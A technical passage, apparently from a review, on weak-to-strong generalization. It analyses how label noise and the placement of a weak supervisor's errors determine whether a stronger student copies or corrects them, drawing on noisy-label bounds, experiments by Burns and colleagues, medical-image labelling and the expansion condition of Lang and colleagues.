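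Soft labels don't change $\varepsilon$. Training on a soft label $q(x)$ with cross-entropy is equivalent to training on labels drawn from it, so $\tilde\eta(x)=q(x)$. If the true label is 1, the signal is $2q(x)-1$ when $q(x)$ is above one half and 0 otherwise. Labels of 99% and 51% have signals of 0.98 and 0.02, and the student learns the right class from either with enough data. A label of 49% has no signal. The share of inputs without a signal is therefore still the share on which the supervisor's top class is wrong.

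The bound requires 2,500 times as many examples for a signal of 0.02 as for a signal of 1. This overstates the difficulty for a student trained on soft labels, because it learns from the probabilities themselves and has no random draws to average out. Any advantage of soft labels over hard ones must come from something these bounds leave out, such as how a limited student spreads its errors.

### What the student can distinguish

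The derivation above assumes the learner uses the entire input, but the theorems also hold when it uses only some features $\varphi(x)$, as the linear classifiers on DINOv2 features did. The flip rate at a feature value $z$ is then the student-relative rate $\rho_\varphi(z)$, and if inputs with the same features also share a true label, the signal is $\max\{1-2\rho_\varphi(z),0\}$.

The earlier example had 1,000 inputs in groups of 250 and 750, with 200 mistakes among them. If both groups have the same error rate, each has a signal of 0.6, so $\varepsilon$ is 0. If 160 of the mistakes are in the small group, its signal is 0 and the large group's is 0.89, so $\varepsilon$ is 25%. In all four cases of that example, $\varepsilon$ equals the error that majority voting produced.

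So the theory allows a student to do better or worse than its supervisor, depending on $\rho_\varphi$. The recipe from CIFAR-10N can't predict which, because it would involve training one model on weak labels and another on true labels and comparing their outputs, which amounts to running the weak-to-strong experiment itself.

### The amount of noise and its location

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, derive a similar limit from the amount of noise alone. Their abstract describes the limit as proportional to the average noise rate, but their theorems use an upper bound $r$ on the sum of the two flip rates at every input. If $r$ is below 1, training that ignores the noise has an error at most $3r$ above that of the best classifier in its class, plus a term that shrinks with more data, and no method can guarantee an excess error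 below $r/16$.

The proof of the lower bound uses two problems that no learner can tell apart, however much data it has. Suppose $r=0.4$. At one particular input, the true label is 1 with probability 62.5% in one problem and 37.5% in the other. In each problem, noise flips the more common label 20% of the time and never flips the other, so the observed labels split evenly in both. Both problems also include inputs whose true labels are certain. Researchers use such inputs to estimate flip rates under class-conditional noise, but these inputs don't help distinguish the two problems.

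These bounds are loose. Symmetric noise at 20% gives $r=0.4$ and an upper bound of 120%, although the noise is harmless. The theorems don't cover fixed mistakes, because the flip rates at those inputs sum to at least 1. The reasoning behind the lower bound still applies to them, because a supervisor that always answers "correct" at some input produces the same labels whether the answer is right or wrong.

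The location of label noise can matter more than its amount. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise*, trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and up to ten classes, and flipped labels in different places. Uniform flips did little harm up to a noise level of $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. When each class flipped into just one other class, the limit was 50%. But when they flipped the labels of the points farthest from the true class boundaries, accuracy fell significantly at noise levels of only 10% and 20%.

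Label flips near a class boundary do less damage than flips deep inside a class, because the true label near the boundary is itself uncertain. If one class has a probability of 55% and the other 45%, choosing the less likely class raises the error at that point by only 10 percentage points. Deep inside a class, the same mistake raises it by nearly 100. Flips concentrated deep inside a class can also give a whole region mostly wrong labels, and the network then draws a new boundary around that region.

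The evidence from real images is weaker. Oyen and colleagues tested four noisy-label methods on CIFAR-10, with label flips that depended on how similar the images looked. At 20% noise, accuracy was 87–90%, compared with 86–91% for flips that depended only on class. The difference was clearer at 60% noise with flips spread over five wrong classes, where three of the four methods did worse with image-dependent flips.

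A weak model's mistakes may well cluster near class boundaries, where they can still do harm. Random label flips near a boundary blur it without moving it, as long as the probability of a flip stays below 50%. In the 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues, an algorithm trained on 5,000 points with such flips classified 99.46% of clean test points correctly. But a fixed supervisor with a misplaced boundary mislabels every input between its boundary and the true one, and a student that can represent the misplaced boundary will learn it.

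### Premises that weak-to-strong training breaks

The upper bound assumes that the hypothesis class contains the noisy Bayes classifier, which is the supervisor itself when the supervisor is fixed. A student that can represent the supervisor copies it in the limit of unlimited data. If the student can't represent it, some misfit remains however much data there is, and the theorem no longer applies. The student can then remain better or worse than its labels, depending on which mistakes it can't represent.

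The sample-size term is also a poor guide for large networks. If $V$ were a million and the student had 10,000 weak labels, $\sqrt{V/n}$ would be 10, and an upper bound of 1,000% on an error rate is uninformative. The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data, while weak-to-strong experiments often use a few thousand examples and stop training early. A student that stops before it has fitted the weak labels hasn't completed the minimization that the theorem assumes.

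A different weakness of the lower bound is that it describes a worst case. In its proof, no other input gives any information about the true class of the input with the misleading label. Real tasks have more structure, such as the resemblance between mislabelled and correctly labelled reviews in the keyword example. A learner that uses this structure can do better than the bound on that task without contradicting it.

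Both bounds assume the learner has no knowledge from before training. In the proof of the lower bound, each class is equally likely to be the true one, so a guess is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$. If a pretrained student already favoured the true class with 90% confidence, and knew to ignore the label at that input, it would be wrong only 10% of the time. Knowing when to ignore the label is the harder condition, because nothing in the weak labels marks the inputs where the student should do so.

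### Predictions for each kind of weak label

The table applies the theory to two-class tasks in which each input has one true label. It assumes noise-ignorant training, enough data, and a hypothesis class that contains the noisy Bayes classifier.

| Weak labels | Relative signal strength | Irreducible term $\varepsilon$ | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 20% everywhere | 0.6 | 0 | The student learns the truth, from roughly 2.8 times as many examples |
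| Random flips at rates that vary with the input but stay below a cap under 50% | $1-2\rho(x)$ | 0 | The student learns the truth, most slowly where the rate is highest |
| Random flips at rates above 50% on some inputs | 0 on those inputs | The share of those inputs | The student learns the wrong label there |
| Soft labels with the right top class everywhere | Above 0 | 0 | The student learns the truth |
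| Soft labels with the wrong top class on some inputs | 0 on those inputs | The share of those inputs | The student copies the wrong class there |
| Fixed mistakes, and the student can distinguish every input | 1 where the supervisor is right, 0 where it is wrong | The supervisor's error rate | The student copies the supervisor and gains nothing |
| Fixed mistakes, and the student can distinguish only groups of inputs that share a true label | $\max\{1-2\rho_\varphi(z),0\}$ | The share of inputs in groups where most labels are wrong | The student corrects the mistakes in mostly correct groups and gets the other groups entirely wrong |

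## Experiments with equally accurate labels and different mistakes

Noisy-label theory implies that two sets of weak labels with the same error rate can produce very different students. Testing this requires sets of labels that are equally accurate but wrong on different examples. Burns and colleagues made such labels in an appendix to their 2023 paper, and later researchers have looked for the same effect in more realistic settings.

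### Linear probes that can copy their supervisor

Burns and colleagues began with a student that was able in principle to match its supervisor exactly. They ran SciQ, a set of science questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and kept the $d$ activations it computed for each question. The supervisor $M_k$ was a linear probe on the first $k$ activations, and the student was a linear probe on those $k$ and additional ones. The student could therefore match the supervisor on every question by giving the additional activations a weight of zero. They trained each supervisor on 10,000 questions with true labels, then trained the student on the supervisor's hard labels for 13,000 other questions.

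The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors on test questions much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned the supervisors' mistakes. The weak labels depend only on the first $k$ activations, so the additional activations didn't help the students predict them, though they might have helped predict the true labels. Agreement was below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attributed to the limited training data and a light penalty on large weights.

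They then randomly flipped some of the true labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. The two experiments used the same task, activations and label accuracy, and differed only in which labels were wrong.

The last version combined both kinds of mistake. Burns and colleagues randomly flipped various shares of the labels from $M_{300}$, the probe on the first 300 activations. A student with all the activations ended up about as accurate as $M_{300}$. If $M_{300}$ is right 80% of the time and a random 20% of its labels are flipped, 68% of the resulting labels are correct, because some flips turn a wrong label into a right one. A student that reaches 80% is then 12 points more accurate than its labels but no more accurate than $M_{300}$. With a strong ceiling of 90%, its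 PGR is 0.55 measured against the labels and 0 measured against $M_{300}$. A positive PGR can therefore come entirely from removing the random noise, while the student copies all the systematic mistakes.

Noisy-label theory predicts all three results, because the most probable observed label is the supervisor's answer in the nested probes, the truth under random flips, and $M_{300}$'s answer in the mixture. The results match the theory so closely partly because the student can represent the supervisor, which is the theory's main assumption. A fine-tuned language model is not guaranteed to be able to represent its weak supervisor. The student in these experiments is also "strong" only in that it reads more activations from the same network.

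### Six ways to place the same errors

Burns and colleagues returned to the language tasks for a test closer to their main experiments. For each dataset, they used six equally accurate sets of labels. One was a weak model's own labels. They made each of the other five by flipping as many true labels as the weak model got wrong, using a different rule to choose which ones.

| Examples with wrong labels | What a student must detect to copy the mistakes |
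|---|---|
| Those the weak model gets wrong | Whatever misleads the weak model |
| A random selection | Nothing general, so it can only memorize them one by one |
| The longest, counted in characters | Length |
| The shortest, counted in characters | Length |
| Those on which the strong ceiling model is least confident | Roughly, its own uncertainty |
| Those on which the strong ceiling model is most confidently right | Roughly, its own certainty |

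The second column is an inference from how the labels were made. The last two rows rely on the ceiling model and the student finding roughly the same examples easy, which they should because both start as the same pretrained model.

PGR varied greatly between these sets of labels. The size of the effect also depended on the dataset. The methods Burns and colleagues tried for improving on plain fine-tuning were as sensitive to the placement of errors as plain fine-tuning. Mistakes that were harder for the student to imitate generally led to better students.

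Training also progressed differently depending on which labels were wrong. With the weak model's own mistakes, the student often generalized well early in training and then learned the mistakes. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, the student started to fit them much sooner. With random flips, generalization often kept improving throughout training. Noisy-label theory describes only the end of training, not which parts of the labels a network learns first.

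The theory explains why length is a bad property for mistakes to depend on. Length is about the easiest property for a language model to detect, and the theory predicts that a student that can tell the longest questions from the rest will give the opposite of the correct answer to all of them.

Placing mistakes on questions where the ceiling model is close to guessing resembles Oyen and colleagues' label flips near a class boundary, and placing them where it is confidently right resembles their flips deep inside a class. Copying mistakes near guessing lowers a student's accuracy only slightly, but the student could have correctly answered the questions where the ceiling model is confidently right.

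### The weak label written into the prompt

Burns and colleagues then made imitation as easy as possible. They added a sentence to every prompt that presented the weak model's answer as the asker's opinion and asked for the student's view. The student could then read the weak model's answer in the prompt instead of having to work it out.

Averaged across tasks, PGR with plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003. With the confidence loss, the training term that rewards confident answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108. This spread is more than twice the average, and the confidence loss still gave a real gain on several tasks.

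This is the theory's worst case, in which the student can distinguish every input on which its supervisor errs. The pretrained model and the questions were the same as in the original experiment, so the student could have ignored the added sentence and learned what it learned there. But repeating the sentence fits the weak labels perfectly, so training did not favor ignoring it. A student's knowledge of the task therefore does not prevent it from learning the supervisor's errors if a better predictor of the weak labels is available.

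The experiment is an extreme case. It shows that the gain disappears when imitation is very easy, but not how much of the gain remains when imitation is moderately easy, which is more likely for a model trained on human judgements.

### Student size and agreement with the supervisor's errors

In the main experiments, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did, especially on language test questions the supervisor got wrong. The trend also held when they measured the cross-entropy between the student's predictions and the weak labels instead of counting matching answers. They trained these students without early stopping, so training was not cut short to keep the larger ones from fitting the mistakes. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least from limited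 data.

Based on capacity alone, noisy-label theory would suggest the opposite trend, because a larger model can represent its supervisor more exactly. The result would still fit the theory if larger models group questions more by meaning, so that a small model's mistakes are more scattered across those groups. But this explanation is after the fact, since nobody had measured how the students grouped their inputs.

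Part of the trend also has a simpler explanation. On a yes-or-no question, a student that is wrong where its supervisor is wrong gives the same answer, whether it learned the mistake from the weak labels or would have made it anyway. Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes is therefore the student's error rate on those questions. Larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so their agreement would fall with size even if every student copied its supervisor's mistakes to the same extent.

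*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives a better measure by comparing the student with the same pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels. The results are averages over 15 tasks and 12 supervisor-student pairs, all trained with the confidence loss. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on true labels got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. So the student learned at most 28.1% of these avoidable mistakes from its supervisor. The true figure is probably lower, because two models trained on true labels would also disagree on some questions.

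In the reverse case, where the supervisor was right and the model trained on true labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike* attributes these answers to knowledge the student lacked and learned from the supervisor's labels. This reading is too strong, because some of these answers could again come from ordinary variation between training runs, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

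On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and their supervisors were at 79.2%. The weakly trained students reached 82.5%, and the models trained on true labels reached 86.3%. At least one of the supervisor and the model trained on true labels was right on 89.2% of the questions, so only the supervisor was wrong on about 10%, and only the model trained on true labels was wrong on about 3%. The corrected mistakes were therefore worth roughly 7 points of accuracy to the student, and knowledge from the supervisor was worth at most about 1.

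### Similarity between supervisor and student before training

If a student gains less when it finds its supervisor's mistakes easy to imitate, it would be useful to predict this before training. *Great Models Think Alike* tests one candidate, the similarity between the supervisor's answers and those of the student before it has trained on any weak labels. The measure corrects for the agreement that two accurate models have by chance. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no answers without probabilities, it is

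$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Models with accuracies of 70% and 80% would agree on 62% of questions by chance, since both are right on 56% and both wrong on 6%. If they actually agree on 81%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure replaces single answers with the probabilities that each model gives to every option.

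Across all pairs and tasks, the student's improvement over its own starting accuracy fell as the similarity between student and supervisor rose, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this relationship comes from accuracy, because a student that starts near chance has low similarity to any supervisor and a lot of room to improve. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35. This was still statistically significant, but it accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% for the raw correlation.

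The finding that students more similar to their supervisors gain less agrees with noisy-label theory if similarity is a fair proxy for imitability. But similarity measures which mistakes the student already makes, not which ones it could learn to make. A student might start with none of its supervisor's mistakes and still learn them quickly, as the students trained on the long-question labels did. The paper also acknowledges that its evidence is only a correlation. Showing that similarity causes the smaller gain would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

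The paper also compared 130 language models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. It suggests that this could reduce the gains from training one model on another's labels. But it compared models of about the same accuracy, whereas a weak supervisor is by design less accurate than its strong student.

### Mistakes concentrated in a minority group

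Weak models also make mistakes because their training data were unbalanced. If most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, a classifier may rely on the background and misclassify the few cows in deserts. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) studies what happens when a student learns from such a supervisor.

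Their theory concerns the prediction of a number by linear regression on fixed pretrained features. Both models can represent the truth exactly, so the supervisor's errors come only from having learned from a limited number of noisy examples. Let $a$ be the share of the minority group in the supervisor's training data, $b$ its share in the data that the supervisor labels for the student, and $t$ its share in the test data. If supervisor and student represent group membership in completely different ways, and the student has plenty of weak labels, their squared errors above the unavoidable minimum approach

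$$\text{supervisor: } c\,\big[\,p + s\,(t-a)^2\,\big], \qquad \text{student: } c\,\big[\,1 + s\,(b-a)^2\,\big].$$

Here $c$ depends on the noise in the true labels and how many of them the supervisor had. The parameter $p \ge 2$ measures how much the supervisor's features mix group membership with the content that matters, and $s$ measures how far apart the two groups are in those features.

The squared terms arise for the same reason that the uncertainty of a fitted line is smallest in the middle of the data and grows towards the edges. The supervisor is most reliable for the mixture of groups on which it trained. A student that can't represent the group-related part of its supervisor's errors averages them over its own data. The average is small if the student's data have the same mixture as the supervisor's, and grows as the mixtures become more different.

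For example, suppose $p = 5$, $s = 100$, the supervisor's data are 40% minority and the test data are 50% minority. The supervisor's error is $6c$. The student's error is $c$ if its data are also 40% minority, but $10c$ if they are only 10% minority. In the second case the student is worse than the supervisor, and more weak labels would not help. The gain is smaller when supervisor and student represent groups in similar ways, which fits the correlation in *Great Models Think Alike*.

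Liu and colleagues tested this with five pretrained image models, training only a classifier on top of the frozen features. They used four datasets with a known misleading feature, such as Waterbirds, where the background usually goes with the type of bird. When the supervisor was trained on balanced groups, the student gained more as its own data became more balanced. When the supervisor was trained on the original unbalanced data, in which the minority made up 5% or less, the student gained on all four datasets if its data were equally unbalanced, and the gain shrank as its data became more balanced. Both patterns held for average accuracy and, in the three datasets with a clear worst group, for accuracy on that group.

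The second pattern is surprising because balancing the data is the usual remedy for this kind of bias. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of where the mistakes fall. An unbalanced supervisor is wrong more often on the minority group, so adding minority examples also makes the weak labels less accurate overall. The results for balanced supervisors are less affected by this problem, since a balanced supervisor should be about as accurate on either group.

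Noisy-label theory only partly covers these results, because in its bounds the mixture of groups does not affect a flexible student with enough data. The mixture matters here because the student is a linear classifier on frozen features, which has to compromise between groups.

Liu and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group each example belongs to. They retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less than cross-entropy does. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the mean relative improvement ranged from 4.32% to 11.73% across datasets. When the supervisor's training data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced, the confident examples contained fewer members of the minority, so selecting them moved the student's data towards the mixture the supervisor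 was trained on.

### Labels from a medical image model

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) compares real labeling mistakes with random flips, the usual baseline, on medical images. The supervisor is BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million biomedical figures and captions, which labels an image by matching it against short text descriptions. The students are smaller networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and each trains on BiomedCLIP's labels mixed with a few true ones. The experiment therefore differs from weak-to-strong training, where the student is larger than the supervisor and gets no true labels.

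For each dataset, Xu and colleagues also randomly corrupted the true labels at BiomedCLIP's error rate. They measured results by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Images | Weak labels | Error rate | True labels | AUC with BiomedCLIP's labels | AUC with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, cancer or not | 50,000 | 27.2% | 10 | 0.844 | 0.946 |
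| | | | 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions, 8 diagnoses | 5,000 | 20.5% | 10 | 0.593 | 0.782 |
| | | | 1,000 | 0.738 | 0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 findings | 5,000 | 28.3% | 50 | 0.621 | 0.588 |
| | | | 1,000 | 0.627 | 0.600 |

The tissue images are the cleanest test because the task has two equally common classes and BiomedCLIP answered the same question the student had to learn. The student trained on BiomedCLIP's labels reached an AUC close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84. The same network reached 0.970 when trained on 5,000 true labels alone, so its features could support a much better classifier. When Xu and colleagues added BiomedCLIP's labels to those 5,000 true ones, AUC fell to 0.954 with 1,000 weak labels, 0.937 with 5,000 and 0.874 with 50,000. Noisy-label theory predicts this when the mistakes are fixed and the student can represent them.

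Student size made little difference. Six networks with between 8 and 89 million parameters all reached a best AUC between 0.841 and 0.865 when they had at most 50 true labels. Xu and colleagues conclude that the supervisor, rather than the student's capacity, limits performance. On OpenAI's language tasks, by contrast, larger students recovered more of the gap. A likely reason is that a larger language model gains more knowledge relevant to the task from pretraining, whereas a larger network pretrained on everyday photographs doesn't necessarily gain more knowledge about lymph nodes.

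On the chest X-rays, random flips did more harm than BiomedCLIP's mistakes. Most of the findings are rare, so random flips create far more false positives than true ones. If 50 of 5,000 X-rays (1%) show a finding, flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 36 of them marked as positive and adds about 1,400 false positives. Random flips don't change which images are most likely to have the finding, so a student with unlimited data would still rank them correctly, but 5,000 labels are far too few. BiomedCLIP gave each X-ray a single score for looking abnormal, which Xu and colleagues used for all 15 labels. The score is crude, but it is positively correlated with most of the findings. With 100 true labels, the AUC for edema (fluid in the lungs) was 0.799 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.592 with random flips.

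The result is therefore compatible with noisy-label theory, which guarantees recovery from random flips only with enough data. The comparison is also less exact than the one on tissue images, because the two sets of labels may differ in accuracy on any given finding. The 28.3% is BiomedCLIP's error rate for whether an X-ray is abnormal, but the random labels apply that rate separately to each of 15 findings.

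The crude score also produced the clearest example of students copying a mistake. One of the 15 labels is "No Finding", which applies to more than half of the X-rays. A high abnormality score is evidence against this label, but it was treated as evidence for it. Students trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUC of 0.284 on "No Finding", far below chance, so they tended to rank ill patients as healthier than healthy ones.

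Robinson and colleagues found that a network's mistakes harmed the learner no more than random ones, but their learner also trained on true labels alone in a separate stage. Xu and colleagues instead averaged the loss over all the labels, so 1,000 true labels among 50,000 weak ones carry about 2% of the weight.

### Human mistakes

None of the experiments above used labels from people, the supervisors that the weak models stand in for. Burns and colleagues note that it is trivial to choose mistakes that a student recovers from well, such as random ones, but that these have little in common with the mistakes a human supervisor would make. They suggest that future work could use supervisors with limited knowledge, such as eight- or nine-year-olds.

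They also warn that their students may not already have features for imitating a small language model, whereas future models will probably have features for imitating people. Agreement with the supervisor could then rise with student size instead of falling, and the student would behave more like the nested probes or the student with the answer in its prompt. This is a conjecture, but the synthetic experiments do establish one part of it: a student that can easily predict its supervisor's mistakes will tend to copy them.

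The mistakes in CIFAR-10N's human labels behaved mostly like random flips, which is some counterevidence. But those labels come from crowd workers sorting small photographs, a task people can do well if they pay attention. Mistakes from carelessness vary from one photograph to the next. A shared misconception, or a shared preference for answers that sound authoritative, would cause the same mistake on every example of a given kind, and adding annotators with the same bias would not correct it.

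The synthetic flips also follow one simple rule at a time. Human mistakes probably depend on several properties at once, such as the length of an answer, its tone and whether it agrees with what the rater already believes. A student may detect only some of these properties, and would then copy part of the error and average out the rest, as in the mixture experiment. How large each part would be for real human judgements is unknown.

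Finally, all of these labels were fixed before the student began to train, whereas in reinforcement learning the model being trained generates the answers to be judged. Burns and colleagues trained reward models but did not use them for reinforcement learning. If a reward model has copied the human habit of overrating confident answers, training a model against it will produce more confident answers, and a growing share of the examples will have misleading labels.

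## Pseudolabel correction and the expansion condition

Noisy-label theory depends on which inputs the student treats alike, but researchers cannot observe this directly in a fine-tuned network. Lang and colleagues derive a bound on the student's error from two properties that researchers can at least try to measure: whether the student gives similar inputs the same label, and whether the supervisor's mistakes lie close to examples it labelled correctly. This bound can be lower than the supervisor's error. They use the term "pseudolabel correction" for this kind of improvement on examples that the supervisor labelled.

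In the keyword example, suppose a negative review describes watching a film as "an incredible burden". The rule wrongly labels the review positive because it contains "incredible". If the phrase is rewritten as "a horrible burden", the rule correctly labels the review negative. A student that gives both versions the same answer must be right on both or wrong on both. If it copies the mistake on the original, it also has to contradict the correct label on the rewrite, and training penalizes that.

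### Neighbourhoods and robust students

A neighbourhood function $\mathcal{N}$ assigns to each input $x$ a set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of inputs that count as close to it. For text, this could be the set of fluent paraphrases, or all texts whose representation vectors lie within some distance of $x$'s. The theory only requires symmetry, meaning that if $x'$ is in $\mathcal{N}(x)$, then $x$ is in $\mathcal{N}(x')$. The neighbourhood of a set contains every input that neighbours at least one of its members.

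A student is robust at $x$ if it gives $x$ and all of $x$'s neighbours the same label. Researchers call this adversarial robustness, because an opponent who could swap $x$ for any neighbour could not change the student's label. Let $\nu$ be the share of labelled examples at which the student is not robust.

### Expansion

The analysis takes one true class at a time. Expansion describes how the class's well-labelled examples, a share $1-\alpha$, connect to its mislabelled ones, a share $\alpha$ below one half. It holds with parameters $c$ and $q$ if every set $U$ of well-labelled examples that is large enough has enough mislabelled neighbours:

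$$P(U \mid \text{well-labelled}) > q \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid \text{mislabelled}) > c\,P(U \mid \text{well-labelled}).$$

The two sides of the inequality are shares of different sets. Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, of which the supervisor mislabels 200, and $c$ is 0.5. Any 400 of the 800 well-labelled examples are half of them, so their neighbours must include more than a quarter of the mislabelled examples, which is more than 50. The parameter $c$ cannot exceed 1, because the well-labelled examples together cannot have more than all of the mislabelled ones as neighbours. The parameter $q$ exempts small sets from the condition, since they could easily have no mislabelled neighbours.

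Lang and colleagues require expansion only of sets that a student could produce, because requiring it of every set would be unrealistic. Each candidate in the hypothesis class defines one such set, which contains the well-labelled examples on which the candidate is both correct and robust. A richer class produces more of these sets, and some may have few mislabelled neighbours, so $c$ depends on the student as well as on the data.

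### The theorem

Let $m$ be the misfit, the share of the class's labelled examples on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and let $e$ be the student's true error on the same examples. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that

$$e \;\le\; m + \alpha\Big(1 - \tfrac32 c\Big) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\nu,$$

provided that two conditions hold. Expansion must hold with a $q$ below $\tfrac34(1-2\alpha)$. And the share of examples on which the student either disagrees with the weak label or is not robust must be at most $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$, which means that the student must fit the weak labels reasonably well.

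For a fully robust student, the last term vanishes and the bound becomes $m + \alpha(1-1.5c)$. Without expansion the bound is $m+\alpha$, the same inequality that noisy-label theory gives for a fixed supervisor. Expansion lowers the bound by $1.5c\alpha$, so the student is guaranteed to beat its supervisor when its misfit $m$ is smaller than $1.5c\alpha$.

### Why it holds

With two classes and a fully robust student, the proof is a counting argument. Let $g$ be the share of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right, and $b$ the share of mislabelled examples that it corrects.

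Take any well-labelled example that the student gets right, and suppose it has a mislabelled neighbour. The student gives the neighbour the same answer, and both have the same true class, so the student is right there too. By expansion, the mislabelled examples that it gets right in this way are at least $c$ times as large a share as the well-labelled ones it started from:

$$b \;\ge\; c\,g.$$

The student disagrees with the weak labels in two situations: when it gets a well-labelled example wrong, and when it corrects a mislabelled one. Its true errors are also of two sorts, well-labelled examples that it gets wrong and mislabelled ones that it copies. So

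$$m = (1-\alpha)(1-g) + \alpha b, \qquad e = (1-\alpha)(1-g) + \alpha(1-b),$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$e = m + \alpha - 2\alpha b.$$

Each supervisor mistake that the student corrects therefore adds two errors to the trivial bound and none to the student's actual total, because the bound counts it once as a disagreement and once as a supervisor error that the student might have copied.

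It remains to show that $b$ is at least $\tfrac34 c$. If it were smaller, then since $b \ge cg$, the share $g$ would be below three quarters, and the student would get more than a quarter of the well-labelled examples wrong. Its misfit would then exceed $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$, contradicting the theorem's condition. Putting $b \ge \tfrac34 c$ into the last equation gives the theorem. The condition on $q$ ensures that the set of well-labelled examples the student gets right is large enough for expansion to apply. With more than two classes, a student can disagree with a wrong label and still be wrong, so the equation becomes an inequality in the direction the proof needs.

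The three quarters is a convenience. Lang and colleagues chose it because the resulting condition on the student held in their data. A tighter version in their appendix avoids it by relating $b$ to the student's overall accuracy. For a fully robust student it is

$$e \;\le\; \frac{m - \alpha(2c'-1)}{1-2c'\alpha}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1-\alpha+c\alpha}.$$

### Copies and random noise as the two extremes

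A perfect copy of the supervisor has no misfit and an error of $\alpha$. If it were fully robust, the theorem would require $\alpha \le \alpha(1-1.5c)$, which is false for any positive $c$. The counting argument leads to a contradiction more directly. A copy is right on every well-labelled example, so $g=1$ and $b$ must be at least $c$, but it corrects none of the supervisor's errors, so $b=0$. Where expansion holds, then, a student can copy its supervisor only by giving some neighbours different labels. This does not guarantee improvement, since a student can fail to copy its supervisor and still do worse.

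The earlier example with 1,000 inputs and 200 mistakes shows what $c$ measures. Suppose all the inputs belong to one class, and an input's neighbours are the inputs that the student cannot distinguish from it. The student is then fully robust by construction.

| Where the 200 mistakes fall | What the student can tell apart | $c$ | Misfit | Simple bound | Tighter bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
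| 50 of 250 and 150 of 750 | The two groups | 1 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 160 of 250 and 40 of 750 | The two groups | 0.225 | 13% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| 160 of 250 and 40 of 750 | The two groups, and the 160 mislabelled inputs within the small one | 0.2 | 4% | 18% | 16% | 16% |
| 160 of 250 and 40 of 750 | Every input | 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The value of 0.225 comes from the 710 well-labelled inputs in the large group. They are 89% of the well-labelled inputs, but the only mislabelled inputs among their neighbours are the 40 in the same group, which are 20% of the mislabelled inputs. In the third row, the 90 well-labelled inputs of the small group have no mislabelled neighbours, which would make $c$ zero if they counted. They are only 11% of the well-labelled inputs, so setting $q$ at 12% excludes them.

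The tighter bound is exact in all four cases. With $c=1$ it reduces to $e \le (m-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$, the formula for two-class symmetric noise solved for the true error. So $c=1$ describes mistakes that look random to the student within a class, and $c=0$ gives the trivial bound. Real supervisors fall between these two extremes.

Random-looking mistakes also arise in co-training, where two learners see different parts of the same input. One might classify a web page by the links pointing to it and the other by the words on it. If links and words are independent given the page's class, a student that reads only the words can't predict when labels based on the links will be wrong. Lang and colleagues show that expansion then holds with $c=1$ and $q=0$, and that their theorem recovers the bound Blum and Mitchell proved for this case in 1998.

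### Movie reviews labelled by two words

Lang and colleagues tested the condition in 2024 on IMDb, a dataset of 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. The supervisor is the keyword rule, which here labels a review by whichever of its two words appears more often and abstains on ties. It labels 6% of the reviews. Among those, it is wrong on 11% of the negative reviews and 33% of the positive ones, perhaps because a positive review can use "horrible" to describe a villain.

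The student is a linear probe on SentenceBERT vectors. They trained it five times, each on a different random 80% of the labelled training reviews, and used its agreement with the rule on the other 20% to decide when to stop, without using true labels. They did not tune the learning rate or the penalty on large weights.

To estimate $c$, they needed pairs of neighbours, one mislabelled and one correctly labelled. A finite sample of reviews contains almost no paraphrase pairs, so they generated them. For each mislabelled review, a paraphrasing model wrote a version without either keyword. GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence of that version to include the correct keyword, which gave a review that the rule labels correctly. They used a classifier trained on true labels to check that the sentiment had not changed.

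Lang and colleagues estimated $c$ for each student by dividing the share of these rewritten reviews that the student gets right by the share of ordinary well-labelled reviews that it gets right. The first share can only understate the true share of mislabelled reviews with a suitable neighbour, because the search finds only one neighbour for each review and the student may be right on another. The theorem uses the smallest ratio over the whole hypothesis class, but finding it is intractable, so they took the smallest among their five trained students.

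| | Negative reviews (class 0) | Positive reviews (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error, $\alpha$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, $c$ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Misfit, worst of five runs | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Trivial bound, $m+\alpha$ | 0.23 | 0.62 |
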